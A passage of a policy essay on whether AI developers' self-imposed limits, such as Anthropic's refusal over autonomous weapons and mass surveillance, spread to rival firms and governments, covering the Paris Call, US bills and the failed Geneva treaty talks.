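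The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability p to each word that comes next (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Its loss L is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one third, the perplexity is 3. Better models score lower, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

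Anthropic answered four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he sees drawbacks to using loss as a limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab could stop at the agreed loss and then make the model more capable through reinforcement learning without breaching the limit.

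This exchange is a small example of reciprocity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data that labs rarely share, and a competitor did the same within about two weeks. But the disclosures required little sacrifice, and both companies are American. OpenAI hasn't said what the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. A similar disclosure from DeepSeek or Moonshot would be much better evidence of whether restraint can spread between rival states.

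The critics' complaint would also apply more strongly to an American-only ceiling than to any ban on autonomous weapons, because a ceiling would hold back every military use of AI and leave the Pentagon with no competing American supplier. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail closed models by roughly three to eight months. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the Chinese labs would reach the ceiling in roughly three to eight months and lead for the remaining four to nine. They might slow down without newer American models to copy, but nobody knows by how much.

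Other companies have written rules for themselves without asking anything of competitors. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability and requires the company's models to accept shutdown. THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

### The Paris Call and who stayed away

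On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree a declaration on advanced AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites earlier joint work as its basis, including the commitments companies made in Seoul. This is the clearest case of governments citing developers' promises in a shared text.

The developers who signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting down models within their control. They also agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to decline. Governments and companies agreed to share information about serious incidents. The signatories want to prevent loss of control and the use of models to mount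 cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The declaration contains nothing about autonomous weapons, targeting or surveillance.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government's later list has nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

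Of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in the summer of 2025, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed. No Chinese developer did, though Zhipu had joined the Seoul commitments two years earlier. These absences matter more than the participants' enthusiasm, because the states and companies most involved in military AI are the ones whose agreement would change how it is used.

### Governments' own declarations on military AI

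Governments have also tried to agree on rules for armies. In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree, for example, to review the legality of AI weapons, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any type of weapon.

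The American launch took place during the first of three international summits on responsible military AI. By Reuters' counts, support for the summits' closing texts has since fallen.

| Summit | Countries backing the closing text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

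At A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. His remark is direct evidence that the sceptics' reasoning influences governments, but it was about what states would promise, not what companies refuse.

The American change of position also came before the Anthropic dispute. The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against the one in 2025. Hegseth issued his memorandum on military AI in January 2026, and the A Coruña summit ended three weeks before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. The dispute therefore can't have caused the change. More likely, the same new policy produced both.

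### Bills in Congress

Developer limits have had their clearest political effect in the US Congress. In March 2026, weeks after the ban on Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff began work on a bill to write Anthropic's red lines into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee later put a "human judgment" requirement for autonomous weapons in its draft defence bill.

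The first two prohibitions in Slotkin's bill match the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop, and she introduced the bill weeks after the refusal, so the refusal very likely influenced it. Lawmakers had discussed autonomous weapons for years, but the refusal gave them a specific dispute to settle. The committee's requirement is harder to attribute to Anthropic because the Pentagon has had its own directive on human judgment since 2012.

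A statute would answer Michael's complaint that companies add rules Congress never passed. But the government could no longer avoid the limit by changing suppliers, so a statute would also fully expose the United States to the disadvantage critics fear.

Congress can make that trade-off more carefully than a company can. It can hold hearings with classified evidence, allow exceptions for missile defence, and amend the law when rivals change their behaviour.

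### The Geneva conference

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

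Most states at the UN talks in Geneva wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. By midweek the campaign's own count had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Guardian put the number at more than 100. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, led a push to finish a treaty within a year.

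Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and opposed formal negotiations throughout. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority weakened its own text to win over Moscow and Washington.

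| When | What the text would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

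States adopted the last version of the mandate, and government experts will report back in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted more accepted it because they feared leaving with nothing. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called it a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The mandate commits states to drafting a text, but Russia or the United States can still veto that text.

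Support for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons had passed Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold long before the conference. This made little difference because the critical states were not among the supporters, and the consensus rule gave each of them a veto. Campaigners against landmines solved the same problem in 1996 by moving negotiations to Ottawa, and Løvold expects supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to change forums too. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty reached that way, and members that border Russia might come to regret joining, as Finland did with the mine ban treaty.

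The Dutch government lists Britain and Japan as signatories to the Paris Call, but according to Politico's sources, both resisted binding rules in Geneva less than two weeks later. Governments find it much easier to agree that models should be safe than on what their own armed forces must give up.

### Whether anyone cited a company

Neither Løvold's detailed account of the Geneva negotiations nor Stanciuc's mentions any company's limit, and both attribute the result to Russian and American objections. If developer limits were helping states to agree, someone there might have cited Anthropic's refusal as proof that human control is workable, or its punishment as proof that companies need a law behind them. The accounts are only weak evidence that limits had no effect, since the last negotiations took place behind closed doors and much of the argument was over single verbs. But they give no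 support to the idea that company refusals are shaping the treaty or spoiling it.

In March, Yang (2026) interviewed two Chinese academics about the dispute for *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argued, much as Anthropic does, that current language models are too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon's demands could feed an arms race. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing companies for their guardrails encourages the industry to "prioritize contracts over constraints".

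Both men treated the affair mainly as evidence about the American government. A company runs this risk when it sends a signal that its own government rejects. China's defence ministry took a similar line that month. Its spokesman warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to a future like the one in the film *The Terminator*.

Sun wants all states to agree first on a minimum standard of "meaningful human control" over the most dangerous lethal uses, then put it into national policy and international agreements. He thinks the greatest obstacles are a lack of trust between the great powers and of common definitions that governments can act on. He also warned that outsiders can't easily verify compliance, because inspectors can't count AI as they would weapons, and companies and armed forces keep it secret. Neither academic suggested that Chinese developers should adopt Anthropic's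 limits. They are not officials, and an English-language state newspaper has an obvious interest in publishing criticism of the Pentagon, so their views are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

Chinese companies have sometimes limited themselves. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to reduce misuse of a model that anyone could download, not to restrict the Chinese army. The Chinese robot maker Unitree came closer to a military limit in October 2022, when it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree said it didn't sell to the military. A limit on military use had spread from an American company to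 a Chinese one, but the Chinese army seems to have got the robot anyway.
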